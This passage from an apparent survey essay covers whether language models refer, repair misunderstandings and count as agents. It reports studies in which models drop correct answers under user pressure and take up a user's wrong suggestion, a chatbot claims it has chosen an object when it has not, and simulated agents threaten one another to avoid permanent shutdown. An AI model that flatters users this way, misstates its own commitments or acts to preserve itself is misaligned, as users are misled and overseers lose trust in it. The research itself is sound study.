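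Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, rejects the first premise. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie communicates without a sophisticated intention about how the listener will interpret it. A note saying "It's raining" can inform a passer-by even if somebody scribbled it absent-mindedly. These examples count against requiring the demanding intention Paul Grice described, in which speakers intend listeners to recognise what they intend. They count less against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who require only implicit attitudes, and the child presumably does want the cookie.

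Leighton also observes that the people who use and deploy models have their own intentions. If you ask a model to draft an email and then send it, you may mean what the email says. But your intentions don't help explain what the model's answer refers to when you ask who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, because you don't yet know the answer.

### Joining a language that already exists

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of the debate has used the wrong kind of theory, because philosophers have asked whether a model's internal states meet the conditions for meaningful thoughts. A sentence can get its meaning from the existing language it belongs to, while a thought need not depend on a language in this way. Grindrod therefore turns to two theories of how words get their meaning.

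Gareth Evans described a *naming practice* as a body of information that a community associates with a name. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add information. For Peano, they included his colleagues and students in Turin. Everyone who uses his name today is a consumer, relying on what the producers passed down. Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Models have stored a great deal of the associated information and can rephrase and expand on it. On this account, the sentence is about Peano and is false, just as it would be if a person had written it.

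Evans himself thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several people can share a name. Grindrod leaves this condition out, and so needs another way to determine which of those people a name refers to. One option is that later parts of the conversation can settle what a word referred to.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, words survive because speakers and listeners both benefit when people keep using them in the same way. A statement, for example, has the function of giving the listener a true belief. It keeps that function even when it fails, much as a heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood. A word's meaning comes from the history of people reproducing it, whatever its latest producer has in mind. The ants' trail isn't part of that history, because it resembles the name "Peano" only by coincidence. A model, by contrast, writes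 "Peano" because people have used the name successfully to talk about Peano.

A simple counting model would also reproduce words that people had used. Grindrod doubts that its words refer to anything, because such shallow counts probably don't capture why people used a word. A large model's training captures this better, though not in the way that a person learns a word. Grindrod admits that much work remains on words such as "that". Theories that explain what these words refer to without relying on the speaker's intentions usually rely on pointing, tone of voice or what is in view, and a model has little access to any of these.

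### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a view they call "bibliotechnism", which holds that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, and that its output gets its meaning from the text that went in. Similarly, a photocopy of a book means what the book means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model's new sentences can also inherit meaning, because the model copies individual words and arranges them in ways that are sensitive to whether people could understand the result.

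Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Carson intended, while a model doesn't preserve anyone's intentions. They also imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the training text were in English* but otherwise the same, the model would learn the same parameters and write the same outputs. They conclude that the model responds to patterns that accompany meaning, not to whether anyone could understand the text.

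But a photocopier would fail this test too. It would print the same page whether the original was in English or English*, and each copy would still mean what its original meant. So a machine's output can inherit meaning even if the machine is not sensitive to that meaning. Nobody need have intended the model's whole sentence about Peano, but people constantly write new sentences, and readers understand them from the words and the grammar.

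Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a greater difficulty for bibliotechnism. Suppose you describe a stray cat, and a model suggests calling it Marzipan and then writes about Marzipan's adventures. Nobody in the training text used that name for that cat, so the model can't have copied the reference. Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can explain such cases only by becoming so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. It may be simpler to suppose that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They regard this as evidence that it does, for anyone who takes seriously the view that a system has such states if they explain its behaviour well.

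### Grounding through feedback

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no such function, so it can't misrepresent fire. Functions come from history. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive.

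Models get information about Peano indirectly, through what people have written, much as most people get information about uranium. Showing that a model's states have the right function is harder, since pre-training directly rewards only the prediction of text. Mollo and Millière think that post-training can provide that function. If human judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate, they will prefer "Gödel proved it" to "Peano proved it", and training will make answers like the first more probable. This favours internal states that track who proved what, so those states acquire the function of tracking it. If the model still writes that Peano proved it, the model has failed by a standard that comes from its training.

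This depends on the judges, who choose the answers they *believe* to be accurate. If they also thought that Peano had proved the theorem, training would favour the mistake, and the states might then have the function of tracking what judges believe. Mollo and Millière's example assumes that the judges rank answers only by whether they are true.

Grindrod objects that feedback is a small part of training, and that GPT-3 wrote impressive text without it. It would be odd if such a minor step determined whether a model's words have meaning. Søgaard's case of a model that feedback leaves unchanged strengthens this objection. If feedback made reference possible and people kept copying both the earlier and later versions, the internet would be full of identical models, only some of which could refer.

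Mollo and Millière partly avoid this by arguing, more cautiously, that pre-training alone can ground some states in limited domains, as with Othello-GPT's representation of the board. But they accept that two identical models can differ in whether their words refer. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would write the same sentences, but its words wouldn't refer to anything until further training gave its states a function.

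Externalists should not find this absurd. In the Twin Earth thought experiment, someone exactly like you uses "water" for a different liquid. Søgaard also gives links to people a role in reference, so he can't easily insist that identical models must refer to the same things. His objection works better against the claim that feedback in particular makes the difference. He also has a good reason to require more than history, because a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same links to the writers of its training text as a fluent model trained on the same text.

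### What each side must give up

| View | Is the model's sentence false about Peano? | What its supporters must give up |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the community | The idea that referring takes knowledge of the thing or a substantial intention |
| Baggio and Murphy | Only relative to a person's model of the world | The idea that words themselves refer |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, because it has no meaning | The ordinary judgement that models say false things |
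| Grindrod | Yes | The premise that each meaningful use needs an intention |
| Bibliotechnism | Yes, by inheritance | The same premise, at least for copied words |
| Mollo and Millière | Yes, after suitable training | The same premise, and the idea that identical models must mean the same |

For a well-known name such as "Peano", the premise about intentions seems the best one to give up. Other speakers have already fixed what the name refers to, and if the model's sentence isn't about Peano, it is hard to say what the model got wrong. The premise is more plausible for "that" or "here", because often no earlier use has fixed what they refer to.

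If reference is this easy, however, it is weak evidence of understanding. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke has almost no idea who Peano was. Mandelkern and Linzen also argue only that a model's words refer to Peano, not that the model itself refers to him. So a sentence can be false about Peano even if the model that produced it wasn't trying to tell anyone anything.

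## Whether a model takes part in a conversation

Taking part in communication, the last of the four senses of understanding, consists largely of checking whether you and the other person have understood each other. Suppose you and a neighbour are carrying a sofa downstairs, facing each other, and the neighbour says, "Left a bit." Your left is the neighbour's right, so you can ask "My left?" or start to move and see whether the neighbour objects. A model whose words refer to things might still be unable to do this kind of checking.

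### Shared ground and how people mend it

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the standard account of common ground, which comes from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and are aware of sharing. People add to it by making sure the other person has understood each remark well enough for their current purpose. A nod or a relevant reply often shows this. They also try to keep their joint effort low, so two people who repeatedly describe the same odd shape to each other use fewer words each time.

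Repair is what people do when understanding fails. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversations among family and friends in 12 languages, one of them signed. In 48.5 hours, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 84 seconds. They did so in the same three main ways in every language:

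| What the listener does | Example | What it tells the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Signals a problem without locating it | "Huh?" | Something went wrong |
| Asks about one part of the remark | "Who?" | The listener got the rest |
| Offers an interpretation to confirm | "She had a boy?" | The listener probably got all of it |

Asking "Huh?" takes the least effort for the listener, but people tend to ask the most specific question they can, which leaves less work for the speaker. On average, the question and its answer together take no longer than the remark they clarify.

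Birhane and McGann cite the 84 seconds and ask readers how often a chatbot has asked them to clarify anything. They hold that understanding a language means working with others to settle what people mean, and that producing grammatical sentences is no substitute. The comparison is a little unfair to chatbots, because many human repairs deal with noise, interruptions or a distracted listener, whereas someone reading a typed message can just read it again. People are also less diligent about repairs in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that the site's users often start repairs but frequently leave them uncompleted. It is more useful to ask whether a model notices a misunderstanding and can then help to fix it.

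### A world that appears as the player moves

Birhane and McGann compare talking to a language model to exploring a video game such as *Minecraft*, which generates new landscape whenever the player approaches the edge of the existing one. The player can walk forever without reaching the end, and the model likewise generates more text after each prompt. But when the player walks right up to a wall, its surface blurs because the game has no more detail to show. Birhane and McGann think something similar happens when a user asks for specifics in a difficult subject and the model gives vague or invented answers.

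Real conversations also go beyond what anyone has said so far, but in their view, people can check their words against a shared world, as you and your neighbour can with the sofa. The model has only relations between words, so you have to enter its world and "it cannot come to yours".

They illustrate this with a ChatGPT conversation from 19 April 2023. Each answer suited its prompt, but the conversation as a whole was incoherent, and returning to a question after clarifying it did not produce a better answer. They also cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT produced 1,008 jokes, over 90% of which were repeats of the same 25. These examples are now out of date, so the argument about a shared world cannot rely on them.

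The claim that a model is isolated from the user's world fits a chat about medieval history better than it fits a language agent repairing a program. When a test fails, the error message comes from a real program rather than from the model or the user, and both can read it and use it to check what the other says. This shared ground is narrow, but it shows that the model's isolation depends partly on how people connect it to the user's world.

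### Unsolvable problems

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, by Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), tested repair with 2,511 solvable maths problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones. In one unsolvable problem, Faye arranges pencils and crayons in 16 rows, with −6 crayons in each, and the question is how many crayons she has. A person would probably ask whether the minus sign was a mistake.

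The researchers gave every problem to five models and then replied in three ways: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any solvable problem.

| Model | Said that an unsolvable problem had no answer | Kept a right answer to a solvable problem after "Are you sure?" | Withdrew a wrong answer to an unsolvable problem |
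|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% if the user suggested 36 |
| Phi-4 | 45% | At least 97% | About 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 64% | About 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 18% | 57% | 45–52% |

All five models usually gave a number for the unsolvable problems. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a final answer in a box. Many of the wrong answers included a comment that something was odd about the problem, from about 42% for Phi-4 to 70% for Claude. A person who noticed this in conversation would rarely carry on, as the models did, without at least pausing for a reply.

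The models also differed in how they responded to challenges. GPT-4o rarely changed its answer, whether it was right or wrong. DeepSeek changed its answer readily in both cases. It got 95% of the solvable problems right at first, so at the rates that Lachenmaier and colleagues report, asking it "Are you sure?" about 1,000 of them would make roughly 410 right answers wrong and correct roughly 30 wrong ones. Claude kept its answers on solvable problems but was easily swayed on unsolvable ones, where it gave the answer "36" in 1,127 cases. Repair works between people because a challenge makes the other person look at the problem again, whereas these models often seemed to respond to the challenge itself.

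### Missing words

Spoken conversation gives a model more chances to notice that something has gone wrong. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave seven audio models recordings with questions about them. The models received the original recordings, copies with an unimportant word covered by noise, and copies with the answer covered. In one recording, the first speaker likes pasta and asks about the other's favourite food. When the answer is covered, the reply is "I like", then noise, then "the most".

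A model scored 1 for identifying what was missing and asking for it, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The averages below are out of 100. They are not repair rates, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 50.

| Model | Right answers, short conversations | Repair score, short conversations | Right answers, longer recordings | Repair score, longer recordings |
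|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5% | 63.0 | 65.7% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 25.4 | 43.8% | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3% | 1.0 | 53.5% | 5.4 |

Models that answered well when the audio was complete often guessed when noise covered part of it. In another example, one speaker likes Miami and noise covers the other's favourite city. All the models whose answers Huang and colleagues show named a city anyway. Most models did better when the noise covered a longer stretch, which suggests that they have trouble detecting short gaps.

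However, the test is a slightly odd one for repair, because the models were listening to a recording of two other people and had nobody to ask for clarification. Even in the example that the researchers present as a success, the models only report that the food isn't identifiable. None of them asks "You like what?", as a person in the conversation would. The test shows whether a model notices that it has missed something, which it must do to take part in a conversation, but not whether it would then ask.

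### Solving a puzzle together

Poelitz and colleagues had forty people each work with GPT-4.1 by text on a series of puzzles. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the worker, had 24 similar-looking pieces and had to recreate the pattern from the helper's instructions. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress. The same four pieces came up in every puzzle, so the partners could develop names for them.

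Pairs with a shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly than pairs without one, as in earlier studies of human pairs. But neither group got more accurate with practice. In the earlier studies, people who lost the shared view talked more to make up for it. Here, pairs without it did not talk more. They asked for clarification and repaired mistakes less often than pairs with it, and misunderstandings that neither partner could see mostly went uncorrected.

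The transcripts suggest why. With a shared view, one person wrote only "spiral in top left", while the model kept repeating long descriptions such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". In one pair without a shared view, the person asked whether a piece was in the right place. The model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe what they had done. Another person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

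The study didn't test new pairs of people, so its comparison with humans relies on older experiments, some of which used spoken instructions. It does show that GPT-4.1 could repair mistakes when it had a picture of the board, but was much worse at finding out what it couldn't see.

### What clarifying questions do to the user

Birhane and McGann's complaint that chatbots don't ask questions has become less true. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues note in *Is That Clear?* (2026) that assistants increasingly ask about a user's preferences before answering. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which models asked more clarifying questions than people do, although many were too generic to help.

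To study how such questions affect users, Zheng and colleagues asked 180 people to judge an assistant's plans for everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions, for example whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement. A plan might let users install the lock themselves, as they wished, but have it arrive after two weeks.

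| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They accepted more plans, both sound and faulty, so the questions did not make them better at telling the two apart. They were also more likely to accept a faulty plan if the fault was in something the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). The plans followed the preferences people had given, which may explain part of the effect.

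The researchers chose the questions in advance and assembled the plans from paragraphs that models had already written, so the experiment measured people's reactions, not a model's skill in conversation. When people talk to each other, a good question is evidence that the listener is following. In the experiment, a good question gave people a feeling of common ground even when the assistant had ignored a requirement on the user's list.

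These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better. The tested models could ask about preferences, correct mistakes they could see, and sometimes withdraw a wrong answer. They did not reliably notice problems nobody had pointed out, tell good corrections from bad ones, or remember corrections later. A model can therefore do much of what repair involves, but the person usually has to make sure it happens.

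### Twenty questions

If you question a person's statement, you expect an answer from someone who meant something by it. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds doubt that a chatbot gives you such an answer. Their paper *Role play with large language models* (2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions.

In a game of twenty questions, a person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers yes-or-no questions about it. A chatbot can say that it has thought of an object and answer every question consistently without having chosen one. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

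A small example shows why the conversation alone can't reveal the difference. Suppose that the only possible objects are a mouse, a frog, a spoon and a key, all equally likely. An honest player picks the mouse one time in four, and then has to say that it is alive and has fur. A player who picks nothing can make up each answer on the spot:

P(alive) × P(fur, given alive) × P(mouse, given both) = ½ × ½ × 1 = ¼

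Both players produce the same conversations equally often, so we can tell them apart only by rewinding a conversation and replaying it. Suppose the user gives up after learning that the object is alive. Each time we replayed the game from that point, an honest player who had chosen the mouse would name it, while the other player would name the mouse half the time and the frog half the time.

When a chatbot plays a guessing game, we can rerun its answer to the last question. The text up to that question is the same each time, so the network's activity for that text is the same too. If the model names different objects on different runs, it hadn't settled on one beforehand. Naming the same object every time doesn't show that it had, since a model might always say "mouse" just because that is the likeliest answer. A model can also choose a word before it has to produce it, as the experiments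 on rhyme showed. And if the software running the model lets it write "mouse" in a private note and keeps the note in the context, the object is fixed from then on.

Shanahan and colleagues apply the same idea to the chatbot's character. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. On this view, there is a range of possible speakers behind the words rather than a single one.

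The game of twenty questions alone doesn't establish that there is no single speaker. Someone who bluffs through the game without choosing an object is still one person, and a novelist can write half of a murder mystery before deciding who did it. The game shows that a chatbot can say it has made a choice when it hasn't, which is a failure of honesty or self-knowledge in a particular case. To show that there is no single speaker, we would need to find that the opinions, aims and manner that make up a character are just as unsettled.

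Post-training appears to make some of these quite stable. Lachenmaier and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell their five models apart by their wording. It identified the right model 59% of the time from first answers and 85% from answers to the user's challenge, compared with 20% for guessing. But a recognisable manner is only part of a character. Claude was the easiest model to recognise, yet a user could persuade it to accept 36. In these cases, the chatbot most clearly lacked a position that it would hold for good reasons until it was given better ones.

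### Joining a language game

Ludwig Wittgenstein used the term "language game" for an activity in which words count as moves, such as giving orders, telling jokes or making promises. In his simplest example, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Philosophers who follow him disagree about whether a model can take part in such activities.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that it can't, on grounds that have nothing to do with how capable it is:

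1. A sentence counts as an assertion only within a practice in which people hold each other to what they say.
2. To belong to that practice, a speaker must be open to challenge and penalty, and must bear the consequences if others stop accepting its word.
3. When someone uses a model, people judge whether its output is correct, and people answer for the results.
4. The model's output therefore enters the conversation, but the model makes no moves in it.

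If an airline's chatbot promises a refund and the airline refuses to pay, the passenger will complain to the airline, because even a better chatbot couldn't owe anyone money. Fenoglio accepts that communication takes place, since a person can learn from the output and reply to it, but only the person does any judging.

Premise 3 is weaker for ordinary conversation than for refunds. A model that tells a user that a maths problem has no answer is assessing what the user said. Fenoglio could reply that this counts as a correction only if the user accepts it as one, but a person's corrections also depend partly on whether others accept them. The part of the argument about consequences is stronger. Users challenge models, and developers change models that get things wrong, but it is unclear whether this holds the model to account any more than adjusting a thermostat holds the thermostat to account.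 Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the necessary standing.

By Fenoglio's standard, no test of repair could show that a model takes part in a conversation, because taking part depends on its position among people, not its behaviour. Progress in AI therefore can't refute the argument, but it also shows little about a model's abilities. A model could be excellent at finding and fixing misunderstandings and still not count as a participant.

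In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the builder example. A child could learn to bring a slab on hearing "Slab!" without knowing that the word names a kind of thing. If the builder often asks for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child might fetch the pyramid before the builder asks. The builder may think the child shares the plan for a tower, when the child has only learned what usually comes next. Wallis thinks that the child is already communicating, and that language models, in a similar position, "do" language without understanding it.

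This helps show how prediction could pass for a shared purpose. But the child carries real blocks, and the builder will notice if the wrong one arrives. A model trained only on a record of the builder's calls would predict "Pyramid!" after three blocks without ever having fetched anything. Wallis acknowledges a similar limit, suggesting that a model might recommend glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue. The comparison works better for an agent with tools, which can act and then receive the result. Even such an agent differs from the child, who grows up to correct other people's building, partly because adults treat the child as someone who will. The agent may not retain a user's correction after the conversation ends.

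### New words and new conventions

Taking part in a language also means helping to change it. Some online platforms automatically filter posts about subjects such as death, so people who need to discuss them have started to write "unalive" for "dead". Such words are called algospeak.

Birhane and McGann think that language models could not have originated these words. People invented them because they urgently wanted to keep talking, and other people understood them because they were in the same situation. A model can pick up a new word from its prompt, and it could swap one word for another if a user asked, but it has no message it is struggling to get across. Birhane and McGann add that if models felt such pressure, we would probably see them steer conversations towards what they wanted to talk about.

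The argument combines three claims, some of which could be true and others false: that models can't coin words, that they can't establish a word among themselves, and that they have no need of their own to do either. The first is doubtful if coining a word only means producing a new one that others can understand, since a model will readily suggest a name for a stray cat. There is good evidence on the second.

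In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, the software paired two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five games and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

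The winning letter was not always one that individual copies had preferred at the start. In some cases, copies with no initial preference developed a shared one from the particular successes and failures they remembered. A large enough minority of copies that always played a different letter could also overturn an established choice.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may only have been reproducing their training data. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. They also argued that the rules of the simulation made agreement likely from the start.

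In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models how many others they were playing against, and every model assumed a single partner. Repeating a successful letter is the best strategy with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. The copies must therefore have adapted to what happened in the game, which their knowledge of the two-player version doesn't explain. This is a good answer to the claim that they were following a script, although it doesn't rule out that their training data helped them adapt.

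*In Search of Machine Normativity (2026)* raises a different problem. The researchers rewarded the copies for matching, so the experiment shows that models can keep up a convention when given a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own. The paper also describes later simulations in which large enough groups settled on the same word every time. A convention is supposed to be able to turn out differently, as with driving on the left or the right. If the model's tendencies fix the result in advance, the group isn't choosing a convention in that sense.

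The copies also didn't coin anything, because the researchers supplied the letters. The puzzle experiment comes a little closer to algospeak. The software that moved the pieces gave each one a number, which only the model could see. The model began to mention these numbers, as in "ID 10", and some people started using them too, especially when the partners had no shared view. This way of speaking thus spread from the model to its partner, and it made the instructions shorter. The model didn't invent the numbers, but people also often give an existing expression a new use.

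This counts against Birhane and McGann's suggestion that only people can introduce new ways of speaking that others take up, but it barely affects their claim about need. The model mentioned "ID 10" because someone had set it a puzzle, and it lost nothing if the puzzle went wrong, whereas people write "unalive" because they want to be able to say that a friend has died or that they are afraid for someone.

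## The argument that agency needs a self-sustaining body

Enactivists think that a language model isn't an agent, however good it is at puzzles, because it has no life to sustain. Their standard example of an agent is a bacterium swimming towards the sugar it needs to stay alive.

### What makes a bacterium an agent

A bacterium uses sugar to make its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water around it. These parts keep breaking down, so it has to keep replacing them. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, and a poison that damages its membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone judges them so. The bacterium also acts to get sugar, drifting towards water with more of it by changing how often its flagella, the whip-like threads that propel it, reverse direction. It only has to detect whether the sugar around it is increasing or decreasing, so it can do this without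 sensing where it is.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, and doesn't depend on an observer to treat it as one thing.
- Normativity: things can go well or badly for the system, by standards that come from its own organisation.
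- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself adjusts how it interacts with its environment.

The bacterium meets all three, while other cases fall short:

| Case | Individuality | Normativity | Interactional asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Tremor in a person with Parkinson's disease | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cell absorbing something useful by passive osmosis | Yes | Yes | No |
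| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Interactional asymmetry is the hardest to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. Nor is it easy to find in the movement itself. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues locate the difference in how the fall began:

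dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)

Δp = H(S), for a limited time

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the agent can sometimes change one of those conditions, p, as the diver does by jumping off solid ground.

A network of interdependent processes, each of which would run down without the rest, meets all three conditions. This dependence makes an agent precarious. Metabolism is one such network, but the definition also allows for networks of brain activity, habits or social practices. Being alive is therefore enough for agency, though not strictly necessary. A system that merely optimises a function somebody else has fixed does not qualify.

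### ChatGPT and the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

On individuality, they point out that people keep ChatGPT running, and that nothing it writes helps to maintain it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

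On normativity, they argue that ChatGPT isn't at risk of falling apart if it fails to act, and that its goals come from outside, through a training procedure that reduces an error. They add that models can often find mistakes in their own answers, but only when asked. This is less true of a coding agent, which can find its mistakes by running tests without a user's help, although people decided what counts as passing.

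The fact that a model's goals come from outside it is a weak reason to deny that they are its own. Natural selection gave bacteria their response to sugar, and enactivists don't count that against the bacteria. The more important difference is that a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves, while a model that gives a wrong answer keeps exactly the same parameters. So the case against ChatGPT's normativity depends mainly on its lack of precariousness.

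Barandiaran and Almendros make a partial concession on interactional asymmetry, the requirement that an agent be the source of its own activity. They compare a model set going by a prompt to something rolling downhill. But the model's output becomes part of its next input, so a model with memory and tools can partly reshape the hill as it rolls. For example, a coding agent may write a plan to a file and follow it an hour later. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the system more of a source of its own activity, but they still deny that it is an agent, because it has no norms of its own to guide the reshaping.

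### An automaton that can hold a conversation

Barandiaran and Almendros propose calling ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". They distinguish an operation, which a machine carries out but somebody else defines, from an action, which an agent defines for itself. For example, adding up a restaurant bill is an action when a waiter does it and an operation when a till does it.

In this account, ChatGPT is an automaton because it can complete long series of operations without anyone intervening. It is an interlocutor in two senses, since it takes part in a conversation and also stands between its users and a vast body of recorded text. Another name for it in this account is a "library-that-talks". On this view, the user's experience of conversation is real, even though no agent is on the other side. People can imagine both halves of a conversation with an absent friend, and a chatbot supplies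 the other half in actual words.

This account explains how a text can seem purposeful when its producer has no purpose. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord about a broken boiler. Her writing is purposeful because her wish for heating guides the whole letter. A model could produce the same letter, with a deadline and a polite threat, because its training data includes letters from many people who wanted repairs. Barandiaran and Almendros call the model's writing purpose-structured. They also call it purpose-bound, because post-training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable.

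The distinction is clear for a single letter but less clear for a language agent. If the landlord doesn't reply, the tenant will try something else, and an agent with access to her email could do the same. Her persistence is good evidence that she has a purpose, so it is odd to give the agent's persistence no weight. The two still differ in that the tenant is cold and the agent isn't.

### Bodies and stakes

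Birhane and McGann think such differences matter for language as well as for action. People's bodies are involved even when they read. The size of the type or the comfort of a chair affects how they take in a text, but makes no difference to a model. Bodily needs also give people reasons to talk, and these needs and people's social lives shape each other. For example, hunger is one reason societies have mealtimes, which in turn affect when people get hungry.

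Birhane and McGann distinguish precariousness from *precarity*, which is a person's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury through taking part in social life. A shop assistant who is rude to a customer may lose her job, and even small talk in a waiting room can go badly. ChatGPT risks nothing in such exchanges. Birhane and McGann argue that any values involved belong to the user and to the people and companies behind the system.

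For an enactivist, an agent must have something at stake and must regulate its own activity in response to the threat. One could argue that a model meets the first condition because its developer may withdraw it if its answers are bad, but by that standard a toaster that burns toast meets it too. Researchers have since tried to build systems that also meet the second condition.

### Turning the theory into tests

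Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, turn Birhane and McGann's three requirements for linguistic agency into criteria for artificial systems:

SLA(x) = embodiment(x) ∧ participation(x) ∧ precariousness(x)

A system has synthetic linguistic agency (SLA) only if it meets all three:

- Embodiment requires a lasting state that limits what the system can perceive and do, and that its actions change. A simulated body can qualify.
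- Participation requires a continuing exchange in which each side's expressions affect what the other does later.
- Precariousness requires that the system's ability to continue can deteriorate or fail, that this depends partly on what it does, and that the changes affect its later behaviour.

They apply these criteria to several kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Embodiment | Participation | Precariousness |
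|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | No | No | No |
| Personal agent with lasting memory | No | Yes | No |
| News recommender that learns from clicks | No | Yes | No |
| Robot that carries out spoken tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated agent that regulates its own energy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversational agent with a body | Yes | Yes | No |

Six existing systems pass all three tests, and all are simulations. In DECIDE-SIM, four language-model agents lose power every turn, and any agent that runs out shuts down permanently. The agents can negotiate, threaten each other and transfer power. In Survival Games, agents bargain over scarce resources and can die from hunger or poor health.

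Some of these judgements are generous. The news recommender passes the participation test because Chen and Chen count its choice of articles as a linguistic act and the user's clicks as a response. One of the six successful systems, alem, passes the precariousness test even though its agents can return to play after collapsing. A version of the game *Among Us* fails the same test because elimination is only an event within a game that teams are trying to win.

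### An agent that talks to stay alive

To study how the three criteria work together, Chen and Chen built a simulated agent with 350 points of health, which can only go down. In each encounter, a partner makes a request in English, and the agent chooses one of four actions. The partner may then protect it from the damage that the environment would otherwise do. Ignoring random variation, this is roughly how much health an encounter costs an agent in perfect condition:

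| Action | Cost if protected | Cost if not protected |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | Protection not possible | 4 |
| Refuse and appeal for protection | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Answer and appeal for protection | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| Answer and ask for protection in return | 1.75 | 5.75 |

The same events do more damage as health falls, up to nearly twice as much. An agent that always refused silently would last about 61 encounters.

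The agent doesn't know at first which words will win protection. After each encounter, it records the style of the request, the partner, its own action and the result. When a new request arrives, it uses this record to estimate how likely each action is to work, giving more weight to requests in a similar style. It then compares the actions by how long it could expect to live afterwards:

value of an action = Σ P(response | action) × expected remaining life after that response

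Suppose the agent is in perfect condition and expects that an answer containing an appeal will win protection 80% of the time. The expected loss from answering is 1.75 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.55 points, so answering is better than staying silent. If the agent expected success only 20% of the time, the expected loss would be 4.95 points and silence would be better. The agent also allows for uncertainty in its estimates, so it tries actions it has little experience of.

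The partners were also programs. In some simulated worlds, they tended to protect an agent that answered a polite request with an appeal, or a businesslike request with an offer of exchange. In others, they tended to protect an agent that did the reverse. The agents started with no preference. After 60 encounters, they had learned their own world's pattern, scoring 0.16 to 0.19 on a measure where zero means no preference for the right kind of answer. In a world with no such pattern, their final score was −0.016.

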